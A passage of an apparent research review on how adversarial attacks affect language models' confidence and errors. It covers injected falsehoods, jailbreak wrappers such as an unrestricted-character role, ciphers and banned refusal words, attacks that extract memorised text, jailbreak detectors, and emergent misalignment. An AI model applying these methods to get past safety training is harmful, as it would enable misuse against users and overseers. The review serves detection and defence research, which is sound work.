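Two controls on GPT-5.6-luna tested whether the content of the sentence mattered, using 100 items from each task and three sentences per item. The attack's success rate was 22.0 points higher than with similar sentences aimed at an unimportant step, and 26.5 points higher than with neutral restatements of the evidence. So the choice of target and the misleading qualification both helped change answers. The controls do not show what made the wrong answers confident.

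### Do these attacks share a cause?

All three attacks give the model readable, plausible content that favours a particular wrong answer. The comment on the web page states that answer or a premise that leads to it, the tabloid style suggests that a true story is fake, and the extra sentence makes the right conclusion look unsupported. A natural explanation for the high confidence is that the model treats this content as evidence and shifts probability to that answer instead of spreading it across several answers.

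Some of the results fit this well. Nearly all errors on the web pages matched the attacker's chosen answer, although most of the tasks had more than one wrong button. The exception was Luna Decisions under the false premise, where only 78% matched and there were by far the fewest confident errors. The effect of telling Jev 1.13 to ignore the comments also fits.

Other results do not fit. Under the false result, 97% of Jev 1.14's errors matched the attacker's answer, but the model was confident in fewer than half of its errors. The same kind of misleading sentence produced confident errors in GPT-5.6-luna and hesitant ones in GPT-5.4-nano. Confident errors also do not require plausible content. The image classifiers were confident about random noise, and the computed sound in *SOUNDBREAK* carried no message but left VideoLLaMA2 with a mean confidence of 0.85.

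The number of possible answers may explain part of the pattern more simply. When a model has only two answers to choose from, an attack that removes most of the support for the right one leaves it confident in the wrong one, whether or not the attack's content makes sense. The news and code tasks had two answers, as did some of the web pages. In the study of misleading sentences, 14 of the 18 models made confident errors more often on the two-answer code task than on the three-answer medical task, even though the way replies were recorded inflated the medical figures. This comparison is only weak evidence, because the tasks also differ in other ways.

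The evidence therefore suggests, but does not establish, that plausible content favouring a particular answer makes models confident in their errors. None of the three studies compared its attack with one that caused as many errors without favouring any answer. The neutral news rewrites come closest to such a comparison, but they left accuracy largely intact and so produced few new errors in which to measure confidence.

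## Which attacks make a model less certain?

Adding different sentences to the same questions can test whether a model stays confident when an attack favours a particular wrong answer. *Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) does this for an attacker who intercepts a user's factual question on its way to the model and adds a sentence to it. The user never sees the change.

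One of the questions asks who won a Nobel prize for discovering that genes can change position on chromosomes. The right answer is Barbara McClintock. The first attack appends an instruction to respond with a wrong answer. The second puts a false statement before the question, for example that Marie Curie won the prize. The third instead uses an unrelated statement from another question. The researchers drew 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and tested seven models, each only on questions it had answered correctly without an attack. On average, the models got 55.3% of those questions wrong with the instruction, 42.9% with the false statement and 26.3% with the unrelated statement.

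The table gives accuracy under attack, in percent, and average perplexity (1 divided by sequence confidence) for one dataset, Natural Questions.

| Model | No attack: perplexity | Instruction: accuracy | Instruction: perplexity | False statement: accuracy | False statement: perplexity | Unrelated statement: accuracy | Unrelated statement: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.09 | 55.5 | 1.54 | 80.1 | 1.11 | 75.9 | 1.14 |
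| GPT-4o-mini | 1.10 | 9.4 | 1.44 | 71.7 | 1.08 | 78.8 | 1.11 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 1.08 | 37.6 | 1.45 | 77.9 | 1.10 | 57.3 | 1.19 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.19 | 56.7 | 1.85 | 53.6 | 1.23 | 78.5 | 1.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.19 | 46.9 | 1.66 | 42.4 | 1.16 | 74.4 | 1.21 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 1.10 | 13.1 | 1.36 | 29.8 | 1.12 | 55.0 | 1.16 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.15 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 29.1 | 1.12 | 65.6 | 1.22 |

The instruction to answer wrongly raised perplexity far more than the other attacks did. The increase probably comes mostly from the new task, which has many acceptable answers. A model told to name a city that doesn't contain the Prado can choose Milan, Rome, Vienna or thousands of others. Even if it is certain that the museum is in Madrid, it has no reason to prefer one wrong city to another. The higher perplexity therefore doesn't show that the models came to doubt the facts.

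The false statement hardly changed perplexity, and lowered it in three of the seven models. Phi-3.5-mini lost 71% of its correct answers while its sequence confidence rose from roughly 0.87 to 0.89. This attack is therefore among those that leave a model confident. The unrelated statement produced higher perplexity than the false one for every model on all three datasets, although it caused fewer errors on average. This supports the idea that content favouring a particular answer keeps a model confident, but the support is limited because the averages appear to include answers that stayed correct.

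Fastowski and colleagues also report that, under attack, wrong answers were more uncertain than right ones. This pattern is also common without an attack, so it is weak evidence about what the attack did.

### Detecting the altered questions

The researchers then trained classifiers to distinguish attacked from unattacked questions, whether or not the model's answer was wrong, using three scores of that answer: entropy, perplexity and the mean probability of its tokens. They trained a separate classifier for each model and attack. The average AUROC was 0.948 for the instruction, 0.867 for the false statement and 0.89 for the unrelated one. A single classifier for all three attacks did worse, which Fastowski and colleagues attribute to the different levels of uncertainty the attacks produce. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would have to rely on this weaker classifier.

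The 0.867 is surprisingly high, given how little the false statement changed average perplexity. A classifier can use differences that an average hides, such as a wider spread of values. It could also score well by recognising individual questions. The researchers ran each question ten times, and the paper does not report whether they put all the answers to a question in the same set, either training or test.

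### Repeating a falsehood

A false statement can raise or lower a model's confidence, depending on how many times it appears in the prompt. In *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) put a false statement before a question once, twice, five times or ten times. Mistral-7B had originally answered all the selected questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 51.6% when the statement appeared once and 26.5% when it appeared ten times.

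Exposure to false information raised uncertainty on wrong answers by up to 56.6%. But as the false information was repeated more often, all four models in the study became less uncertain about their wrong answers, in the most extreme case falling to 52.8% below the level without any false statement. Repetition also made more answers wrong, so each average covers a different set of questions, which may explain some of the fall. If the rest of the fall is real, a falsehood may confuse a model at first but make it more certain of wrong answers when repeated.

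### Scoring the first ten tokens of a jailbroken reply

Jailbreaks provide more direct evidence of rising uncertainty. Rubenbauer and colleagues built SENTRY, a detector that measures uncertainty in the first ten tokens of a model's reply. It uses TokenSAR, a score that other researchers had devised to detect false statements in models' answers.

TokenSAR gives more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning. A program deletes each token in turn and measures how much the meaning of the sentence changes. Dividing these changes by their total gives weights w that add up to one, and the score is then a weighted average of how surprising each token is:

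TokenSAR = −(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + … + wₙ log pₙ)

With equal weights, this score is the negative logarithm of sequence confidence. The twenty-token reply about the museum, in which the city had a probability of 0.05, would score 0.16 (a confidence of 0.85). If the city carried half the total weight, the reply would score 1.50 (a confidence of 0.22).

The main test used 50 harmless prompts, 50 plain harmful requests and 50 harmful requests in a jailbreak wrapper. For most models, the wrapper asked the model to play an unrestricted character, called for a made-up code, scattered colour names through the text, and banned words that often appear in refusals. The table gives the average TokenSAR score over the middle half of each group and the percentage of harmful requests the model answered, based on a search for refusal phrases.

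| Model | Harmless: score | Plain harmful: score | Plain harmful: answered | Jailbreak: score | Jailbreak: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.42 | 94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.44 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 6 | 1.22 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.74 | 94 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 62 | 0.59 | 100 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 94 | 0.81 | 100 |
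| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 86 | 0.16 | 96 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

On six of the eight models, jailbreaks produced uncertainty scores about three to eight times as high as harmless prompts did. Falcon3 is a weak counterexample because it refused every jailbreak, and its refusals had low uncertainty scores. Vicuna is a stronger counterexample because it answered nearly all the jailbreaks, and did so with slightly less uncertainty than on harmless prompts.

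Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute the rise to safety training, which Vicuna largely lacks. In their view, a jailbreak gets the model to give replies that its training discouraged. But Mistral's safety training also seems weak, since it answered 62% of the plain harmful requests, and its score still rose nearly fivefold under the jailbreak. These percentages are rough because the search for refusal phrases is unreliable for Mistral and Vicuna.

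SENTRY flags a reply when its score is higher than those of three quarters of the harmless prompts. The researchers compared it with two baselines, Llama Guard 3-1B, which is a small model trained to recognise harmful content, and the unweighted average surprise per token. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most jailbreaks and raises few false alarms. SENTRY's F1 was higher than Llama Guard's on six of seven models. The exception was Vicuna, where SENTRY scored 0.45 and Llama Guard 0.88. In a larger test, with 200 prompts of each kind, SENTRY scored 0.77 to 0.82 on Mistral and the four Llama models, but only 0.59 on Vicuna and 0.35 on Falcon3.

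Llama Guard was at a disadvantage because it too had only ten tokens to judge, and it normally needs much more text. The fairer comparison is the unweighted average F1, on which Llama Guard equalled SENTRY for Llama 2 (0.84) and trailed it by 0.07 to 0.15 for the other Llama models. Llama Guard did much worse than SENTRY on Mistral (0.37 against 0.78) but better on Vicuna (0.67 against 0.45).

The threshold may also depend heavily on which harmless prompts the researchers choose. For Llama 3 8B, the 50 harmless prompts give a threshold of 0.21. When the researchers scored 2,000 prompts from another dataset, the middle half of those they counted as harmless averaged 0.24, so the threshold would probably flag more than half of the prompts counted as harmless. Some of these may not have been harmless, since the researchers included every prompt that the model did not refuse.

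### An earlier study of obfuscated requests

SENTRY grew out of a small study by some of the same researchers, *Linguistic Obfuscation Attacks and Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2024). Steindl, Schäfer and colleagues rewrote three harmful requests in convoluted language that hid their meaning, then sampled 25 replies to each version from two sizes of Llama 2. For a request about fake news, predictive entropy in the smaller model rose from 164.0 for the plain version, which the model refused, to 338.6 for the obfuscated one. The other requests showed the same pattern in both models. When the larger Llama 2 first simplified the obfuscated text, entropy fell again.

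Values in the hundreds suggest that the researchers summed the surprise of all the tokens without dividing by reply length. If so, a long answer would have a higher total than a short refusal even if every token were equally predictable. Suppose the refusals averaged 200 tokens and the answers reached the study's limit of 600. The average surprise per token would then be 0.82 for the refusals and 0.56 for the answers, which would reverse the result. SENTRY avoids this problem by using weights that add up to one.

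### Jailbreaks that raise confidence

Vicuna was also an exception in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which used the probability of a reply's first token to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts. AUROC here is the chance that the model is less confident on a jailbreak than on a harmless prompt. One of the attacks, AutoDAN, automatically searches for a natural-sounding prompt that makes a chosen harmful reply likely. Its AUROC was 0.89 on both sizes of Llama 2, but 0.17 on Vicuna-7B and 0.05 on Vicuna-13B. This means Vicuna-13B was more confident on the jailbreak in about 95% of the pairings of a jailbreak with a harmless prompt.

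This may be because the search looks for prompts that raise the probability of a particular reply, so a successful search can directly raise output confidence. Handwritten jailbreaks, which don't come from such a search, gave AUROCs close to chance on Vicuna (0.43 and 0.55) and high ones on Llama 2 (0.92 and 0.83).

Chen and colleagues then raised the AUROC for Vicuna-13B from 0.05 to 0.94 with two changes. They put a short encouraging instruction before the prompt, and they applied temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw token scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Temperature scaling can reverse which of two prompts appears to leave the model more confident. In their example, raw scores of 10, 9 and 1 give the top token a probability of 0.73, while scores of 10, 8 and 8 give it 0.79. Halving all the scores changes these probabilities to 0.62 and 0.58. The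 order reverses because the first set has one score close to the top score, while the second has two that are further below it.

### Are refusals just more predictable text?

*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured average entropy per token in four models' replies to 1,000 jailbreak attempts. Harmful answers had higher entropy than refusals in every model. The last column converts the paper's effect sizes into AUROCs. This conversion assumes that both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

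| Model | Refusals | Harmful answers | Difference | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.684 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.490 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.502 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.365 | 0.72 |

Refusals are stock phrases, so they would have lower entropy than a set of instructions even if the model had no doubt about whether to comply. After "I can't", a model has few likely ways to continue, whereas it could word the instructions in many ways. Shen and colleagues give a similar explanation, tracing the low entropy to refusal templates that models learn during safety training, but they also conclude that safety-trained models have an internal sense of when they should refuse.

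Among the groups of words compared, words of refusal, such as "I cannot", had the lowest entropy, and words of compliance, such as "Sure" and "steps", had the highest. High entropy at an opening "Sure" could reflect uncertainty about whether to comply or refuse. At "steps" in the middle of an answer, it may just mean that several other words would have fitted.

Shen and colleagues then used low entropy as a reward in further training. The share of jailbreak attempts that Llama-3.1-8B resisted rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. Rewarding high entropy instead reduced it to 72.1%. But when training went on too long, the models began to refuse harmless questions. We would expect this if the reward favours refusals because they are predictable, whether or not the request is dangerous.

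### Does comparison with harmless answers solve the problem?

Jailbroken replies may score higher than refusals simply because refusals are predictable. Comparing jailbroken replies with harmless answers removes the simplest version of this confound, because harmless answers are not refusals. In Rubenbauer and colleagues' data, Llama 3 8B scored 0.12 on refusals, 0.15 on harmless prompts and 0.44 on jailbreaks. If the predictability of refusals explained the whole difference, harmless answers should have scored much closer to jailbreaks.

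The comparison doesn't account for some kinds of text being more predictable than others. The jailbreak wrapper requires an unusual character and a made-up code, and it bans words including "it" and "as", so it pushes any reply away from ordinary wording. But a harmless answer may well begin with a stock phrase of its own, which could fill many of the ten tokens that SENTRY examines.

The wrapper seems to affect Mistral's score more than the harmful content does. The score was 0.14 on plain harmful requests, most of which Mistral apparently answered, and 0.12 on harmless prompts, but 0.59 with the wrapper. DeepSeek's first and third quartiles under the jailbreak were both 0.81, so at least half of its replies had almost exactly the same score. Most of its replies probably began with the same words, in which case the score measures a fixed opening and depends little on the individual requests.

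None of these jailbreak studies reports testing a harmless question in the same wrapper. If the harmless question's score rose as much as the harmful requests' scores did, the wrapper alone would explain the result. If it stayed near its usual level, doubt about the harmful request would become a more likely explanation.

Measurements on the prompts themselves also suggest that style plays a part. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertain three models were about each next word as they processed harmful and harmless prompts. Average entropy barely separated the two groups. Whether entropy rose or fell during the prompt was more informative, but less so when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones in style. Entropy tended to fall over harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen but rise in Gemma, which makes it hard to interpret either trend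 as doubt about whether to comply.

### When uncertainty leads to misbehaviour

Uncertainty may also help cause misbehaviour. Language models memorise parts of their training text, which can include private or copyrighted material, and an attacker may be able to make them repeat it. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) found in *Retracing the Past* that a sustained spike in entropy tends to come just before a model releases such text.

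After fine-tuning had weakened the models' safety training, entropy averaged 7.21 bits over the five tokens before a memorised passage, compared with 3.81 bits over the first five tokens of outputs without one. In another setting, where the input was random, the difference was much smaller (6.64 against 6.10 bits). Both comparisons are imperfect because the two averages come from different positions in the output.

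A second experiment provides better evidence of cause and effect. Llama 2 70B released memorised text in 22.2% of 500 attempts when given inputs designed to make it more uncertain, compared with 10.8% for random inputs. The designed inputs may also have differed from the random ones in other ways. Most attempts still released no memorised text, and Ko and colleagues do not claim that high entropy is enough by itself. They do regard it as a necessary step, but a difference between averages cannot support that conclusion.

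Once a model begins reciting a memorised passage, it may assign high probability to each following word. Sequence confidence over the whole output could then be high even though uncertainty spiked at the start. In such a case, uncertainty could be the first stage of the misbehaviour, whereas Hussain and colleagues present internal misalignment and uncertainty as rival explanations of a failure.

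## Do a model's stated confidence, token probabilities and internal signals agree under attack?

Whether an attacked model counts as unsure depends on how researchers measure its confidence. They can ask the model for a number, calculate one from its token probabilities, or look at the computation in its middle layers. A comparison of 30 models across 10 tasks found that the first two often disagree even without an attack. Suppose an attacked model answers that the Prado is in Milan and writes that it is 90% sure, although the word "Milan" had a probability of only 0.40. If the threshold for confidence is 0.60, a researcher who uses the stated number would record the model as misled, while one who uses the token probability would record it as uncertain.

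### Asking the model how sure it is

Obadinma and Zhu tested how attacks affect stated confidence, mainly in Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. They used 200 questions from each of three sets: medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA).

The first attacks tested took no account of confidence. They used film reviews that earlier researchers had altered to make models misjudge the tone. Accuracy fell, but stated confidence dropped by 5% at most.

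Their own attacks use a program that tries small changes to a question's wording and keeps those that lower the model's stated confidence. It rejects changes that alter the meaning too much, and it stops as soon as the answer changes. An attack that swaps in synonyms lowered stated confidence by 5.8 points on average and changed 22% of the right answers. A second attack, which also reorders and deletes words, lowered it by 7.6 points and changed 42%. The second attack also changed 74% of the originally wrong answers, which suggests that many of these were uncertain guesses despite their high stated confidence. Against GPT-4o, the second attack lowered stated confidence by 4.8 points and changed 13% of the right answers.

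The researchers asked for confidence in four ways. The table shows the results of the second attack on TruthfulQA, with all figures in percent.

| What the model had to give | GPT-3.5: stated confidence | GPT-3.5: right answers changed | Llama-3-8B: stated confidence | Llama-3-8B: right answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer and a percentage | 94.1 → 93.4 | 21.6 | 87.1 → 83.1 | 57.1 |
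| Reasoning, then an answer and a percentage | 92.2 → 90.1 | 19.0 | 86.7 → 82.6 | 85.7 |
| A percentage for each step and for the answer | 68.8 → 58.7 | 28.1 | 61.0 → 49.8 | 42.9 |
| Reasoning and a percentage, averaged over three replies | 93.2 → 89.7 | 22.0 | 87.8 → 77.0 | 100.0 |

For GPT-3.5, the confidence gap ranged from 0.7 to 10.1 points depending on how the model was asked for its confidence, while the share of right answers that changed ranged only from 19 to 28%. The program searched separately for each way of asking, so the altered questions were not identical. Even so, confidence hardly fell when the model gave a single percentage, but fell clearly when it gave a percentage at each step. The step-by-step figure is a geometric mean of those percentages, so doubt about one step is enough to lower it.

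Some of the Llama figures deserve little weight. The percentages reported for Llama's reasoned answers on TruthfulQA can only mean that it got 7 out of 200 right before any attack. Guessing among four options would give about 50, so the scoring program probably failed to read many of the replies. The 85.7% in the table is therefore 6 answers out of 7, and the 100% reported for a separate attack with typing errors is 7 out of 7.

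### Stated confidence hardly responds to missing information

Obadinma and Zhu also deleted words from the questions one at a time, starting with the most important. Average stated confidence fluctuated without a clear pattern and stayed within 15% of its original level, even when most of the question was gone. The answers changed more and more often as words were deleted. This is further evidence that a model's stated confidence need not fall when it lacks the information to answer.

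A control experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers added 20 random words on the theme of confidence and uncertainty to the models' instructions. This changed 45% of Llama-3-8B's right answers but lowered its average stated confidence by only 0.3 points. The average combines rises and falls, including a rise of 6.3 points in one setting. When the researchers searched for the most damaging words instead, average confidence fell by 10.3 points, and by 29.5 in the worst setting. GPT-3.5 was much less sensitive. Words found by searching lowered its confidence by 1.6 points and changed 7% of its right answers.

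Both models rarely stated low confidence, whatever the input, but their stated confidence changed by a very large amount when the prompt included phrases telling them to be more or less confident. A stated percentage therefore seems to depend more on how the prompt asks for it than on how much information the model has.

The largest changes in stated confidence came on questions where the answer changed, which Obadinma and Zhu take as a sign that models are most vulnerable when unsure. But on those questions, the confidence scores before and after the attack refer to different answers. If a model is 95% sure of Madrid before the attack and 70% sure of Milan after it, the 25-point difference doesn't measure a loss of confidence in either city. They also ran versions of the attack that targeted only confidence. In those versions, the size of the change in confidence had little to do with whether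 the answer changed.

They then compared stated confidence with the confidence calculated from token probabilities, and found that the two were further apart on attacked questions than on clean ones. They call this a loss of honesty, because the model's words no longer match its internal state. The experiment itself causes some of this widening, because the program searches for wording that lowers stated confidence. The two would drift apart even if the token probabilities did not change. An attack that does not target confidence would be a fairer test. The result does show that the same rewording can affect the two measures differently, so a small change in one does not guarantee a small change in the other.

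### Token probabilities under repeated pressure

An attacker can also challenge a model's answer without changing the question. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested this on nine reasoning models (models that write out their reasoning before they answer), including GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Whenever a model answered one of 700 four-choice questions correctly, the researchers sent it eight challenges in random order, without giving any evidence. In some they only expressed doubt ("Are you sure?"), in others they claimed expertise or said that most people disagreed, and in two they named a wrong answer.

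GPT-OSS kept its right answer through all eight rounds on 95% of the questions it first answered correctly, while Claude 4.5 did so on 48%. In every model, the challenge that politely suggested a wrong answer had the highest or second-highest success rate. Claude 4.5 also switched between right and wrong answers at least three times on 94 of 664 questions, which the researchers interpret as active uncertainty rather than simply giving in.

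They then measured confidence from token probabilities. This confidence averaged 93.5% and was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Its correlation with correctness was 0.07, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and was not statistically significant. The AUROC was 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers attribute this to the model's reasoning, which may produce high confidence whether or not the answer is right. They did not test this by switching the reasoning off.

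The high average owes a good deal to the formula. Each reply had to end with "The correct answer: X", and the researchers took the geometric mean over the three words, the colon and the letter. The first four items are the same in every reply, so a model that is following the format will give them a probability close to 1. If p is the probability of the letter, then

confidence = (1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × p)^(1/5) = p^(1/5)

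| Probability of the letter | Resulting confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 |

If the reported score is the fifth root of the letter's probability, a model that guesses evenly among four letters would score 76%. The reported scores run from 75 to 100%, so this narrow band could cover everything from a pure guess to certainty. A score of 93.5% corresponds to a letter probability of about 0.71, which is lower than the initial accuracy of any of the nine models (82 to 95%). On this reading, the models were not overconfident. The weak AUROC is harder to explain this way, because taking a fifth root doesn't change the order of the scores.

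The researchers also divided the correct answers by confidence into three groups of 193. The switching rates under pressure were 9.3% (18 answers) for the least confident group, 6.7% (13) for the middle group and 6.2% (12) for the most confident. A difference of six answers could easily be chance. The figures also seem to come from one model, since all nine together gave more than 5,000 correct answers. That model is most likely GPT-5.1, which answered 578 questions correctly at the start. If so, we don't know whether Claude 4.5's token probabilities would have revealed the uncertainty that its switching suggests.

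A defence built on these scores did not help either. It writes the confidence of each earlier answer into the conversation to encourage the model to keep its high-confidence answers. GPT-5.1 was right in 98.5% of the follow-up rounds without the defence and 98.3% with it. With random numbers between 0.5 and 1 in place of the real scores, accuracy was 98.9%. The differences are small, but they give no evidence that the real scores helped.

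### Entropy in the middle layers

A model's internal state may carry a signal that its output does not. Nikolenko and colleagues used the logit lens to measure entropy at eight depths in each of three models. They found that whether entropy rose or fell over a prompt was more informative than its average level. Singh and colleagues also used the logit lens, on rewritten news.

Their best score is the share of steps at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model. The table gives its AUROC about two thirds of the way through each model. The first column compares harmful prompts with ordinary harmless ones, and the second compares them with harmless prompts that resemble harmful requests in subject or wording, such as a prompt asking for a fictional biography of an identity thief.

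| Model | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that look harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.759 | 0.436 |

The ranking reverses in the second column, where the harmless prompts generally look more suspicious than the harmful ones. On one of the three collections of harmful prompts, Llama's AUROC fell to 0.09. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful. They attribute the drop to overlap between the two groups, but overlap alone would bring the AUROC to about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.09 means that the score separates the groups well but ranks them in the wrong order. Prompt length could be responsible, but the researchers leave a comparison with length and topic to future work.

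The entropy results also depend on the layer. In Llama, average entropy had an AUROC of only 0.66 two thirds of the way through the model, but 0.91 at the last layer examined. The score based on entropy's direction fell from 0.94 to 0.87 between the same layers. Someone who looked only at the earlier layer would therefore conclude that the level of uncertainty hardly matters, although it was the better of the two measures at the last layer. These figures may overstate performance, because none is below 0.5, which suggests that the researchers counted a difference in either direction as a success.

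There are other reasons not to interpret these results as doubt about whether to comply. The harmful prompts were mostly plain requests without a jailbreak wrapper, and Nikolenko and colleagues did not check whether the models would have answered them. Two of the three models also appear to be base versions without safety training, so a conflict with that training can't explain their results. The researchers do not claim to measure a model's lack of knowledge. They note that ambiguity, prompt length and how a model splits words into tokens all affect entropy, and that the logit lens can distort what a middle layer represents.

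### Are attacked inputs more stable or less?

Another internal signal is how evenly a layer responds to small changes in its input. A change in one direction may move the output a lot, while a change of the same size in another direction barely moves it. The condition number is the ratio of the largest such response to the smallest. Researchers call a layer with a low condition number well-conditioned, or stable, because it responds about equally in every direction.

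Sapenov and Sapenov (2026) compared clean and attacked texts in this way in *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox*, written for the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They used three established attacks: TextFooler and PWWS, which replace words with similar ones, and DeepWordBug, which changes individual letters. Their abstract and slides report opposite results.

| Attack | Abstract: AUROC at early layers, where attacked texts are more stable | Slides: AUROC at layer 12, where attacked texts are less stable |
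|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.72 | 0.907 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.75 | 0.847 |
| PWWS | 0.59 (not significant) | 0.859 |

According to the abstract of *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox*, attacks succeed by finding smooth paths to a wrong label instead of exploiting chaotic behaviour. That would fit a model that is firmly wrong. However, the slides show no usable signal in layers 1 to 9. At layer 12, the last layer of the small language model BERT, the average condition number was 20.2 for clean texts and 38.5 for texts attacked with TextFooler.

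The slides have better evidence than the abstract because they use 1,000 examples for each attack, while the abstract's significance levels would fit samples of only a few dozen. The slides also include a useful control. When the researchers used a version of BERT that had not been trained to classify film reviews, the signal disappeared and AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.55.

Sapenov and Sapenov attribute the signal at layer 12 to the boundary between the two labels, which every successful attack has to cross. If they are right, a high condition number may only mean that a text is close to the boundary. Attacks of this kind usually stop as soon as the label changes, so many attacked texts would be just past the boundary. An honest but mixed review might also be close to it. The slides describe the signal as independent of output confidence but give no confidence figures, so we can't tell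 from them whether BERT was sure of its wrong labels.

*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter et al., 2026) gives some support to the idea of stable errors. It reports that attacked inputs often lie in large, flat regions, where a model is confidently wrong and small changes make little difference to its error. This is closer to the abstract's account than to the slides', but flatness and the condition number are different measures, so the result can't show which account is right.

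### Confidence can change while the answer stays the same

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi et al., 2026) showed that an attacker can change how confident a model appears while leaving the text of its answer identical. In contrast, the random words that Obadinma and Zhu added changed almost half of Llama-3-8B's right answers but hardly changed its average stated confidence. An attack can therefore change a model's answer or its confidence with little effect on the other.

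None of these studies tests whether a model's internal signals still show uncertainty after its stated confidence has stopped showing it. Only Obadinma and Zhu compared two kinds of confidence on the same attacked inputs, and the work on internal signals used other models, other tasks and mostly other attacks. To test this, researchers would have to record the stated percentage, the probability of the answer itself and the entropy at several layers for each attacked question. Hussain and colleagues had enough access to VideoLLaMA2 to do this, but they measured confidence only as an average over the tokens of its replies.

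## Can misbehaviour be told from confusion without measuring confidence?

A model's apparent confidence depends heavily on how researchers measure it, so other kinds of evidence would be useful. Researchers have looked at how well a model does its task after an attack, how sensible its replies are, whether it repeats the same error, and whether it can still recognise a harmful request or a false answer. Much of this work concerns jailbreaks or models with tampered training, and little of it concerns attacks like the one in *SOUNDBREAK*.

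### Can the model still do the task?

If a jailbroken model answers as well as it normally would, confusion is an unlikely explanation. This is hard to check with dangerous requests, because few people can tell whether the instructions would work, and there is usually no version of the model without safety training for comparison. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around both problems by making models refuse questions with known answers, mainly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and marked the answers. The model as it was before it learned to refuse provides the baseline, and the tax is the share of its accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

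jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy on the questions answered under the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. One of the most damaging attacks uses another language model to rewrite the prompt until the target answers. It reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics by 91%, which would take it from 93.9% to about 8%. But a plain counter-instruction in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) did not reduce accuracy, so overcoming a refusal doesn't in itself impair a model.

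A model can comply fully and still be impaired in working out the answer. In one example, the researchers turned a word problem about a cargo worker's pay into one about drug smuggling. The jailbroken model gave a detailed explanation, but it divided the shipments wrongly among the pay rates and arrived at 7 kilograms instead of 20. A test that only checked for refusals would count this as a complete success for the attacker.

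A low tax is therefore good evidence that the model was not confused about the task, but a high tax is harder to interpret. The tax measures a drop in accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the model's probability was spread over several answers or concentrated on a wrong one. The attack may also have made the question unanswerable, since rewriting a problem can remove a number needed to solve it. In some attacks, Nikolić and colleagues guarded against this by telling the rewriting model to change only the context.

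The tax can also mislead because it leaves out questions the model refused. Suppose a model originally answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Under a jailbreak it answers only 20, all of which it originally got right, and now gets 12 right. The tax is (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.80, or 25%, but on those 20 questions the model has lost 40% of its accuracy. One of the jailbreaks succeeded on fewer than 20% of the biology questions, so this selection could matter. Replies in the wrong format count as failed jailbreaks, so the tax may also leave out the most muddled replies.

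More recent models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed the most reasoning. Nikolić and colleagues had tested versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 to 405 billion parameters and found that the larger ones did not keep more of their accuracy. Across the Claude models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions requiring the most reasoning and 12.0% on those requiring the least. Zhu and colleagues used the best of ten prompting strategies for each jailbreak, so their figures show how much ability a determined attacker can preserve.

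Weaker models seem to have lost accuracy partly because they could not read the questions. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks put the question into a cipher. In a sample of transcripts from three models, success at decoding correlated strongly with success on the task (0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. A model that can't read a question lacks the information to answer it, even if it is willing. The same jailbreak may therefore confuse a weak model but not a strong one.

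### Scoring alignment and coherence separately

Another approach is to have a second language model score each reply for alignment (how well it fits human values) and coherence (how much sense it makes). A harmful but sensible reply should score low on alignment and high on coherence, while a muddled one should score low on coherence.

Researchers have used these scores to study emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on ordinary, unrelated questions. This attack targets the model's training rather than its input.

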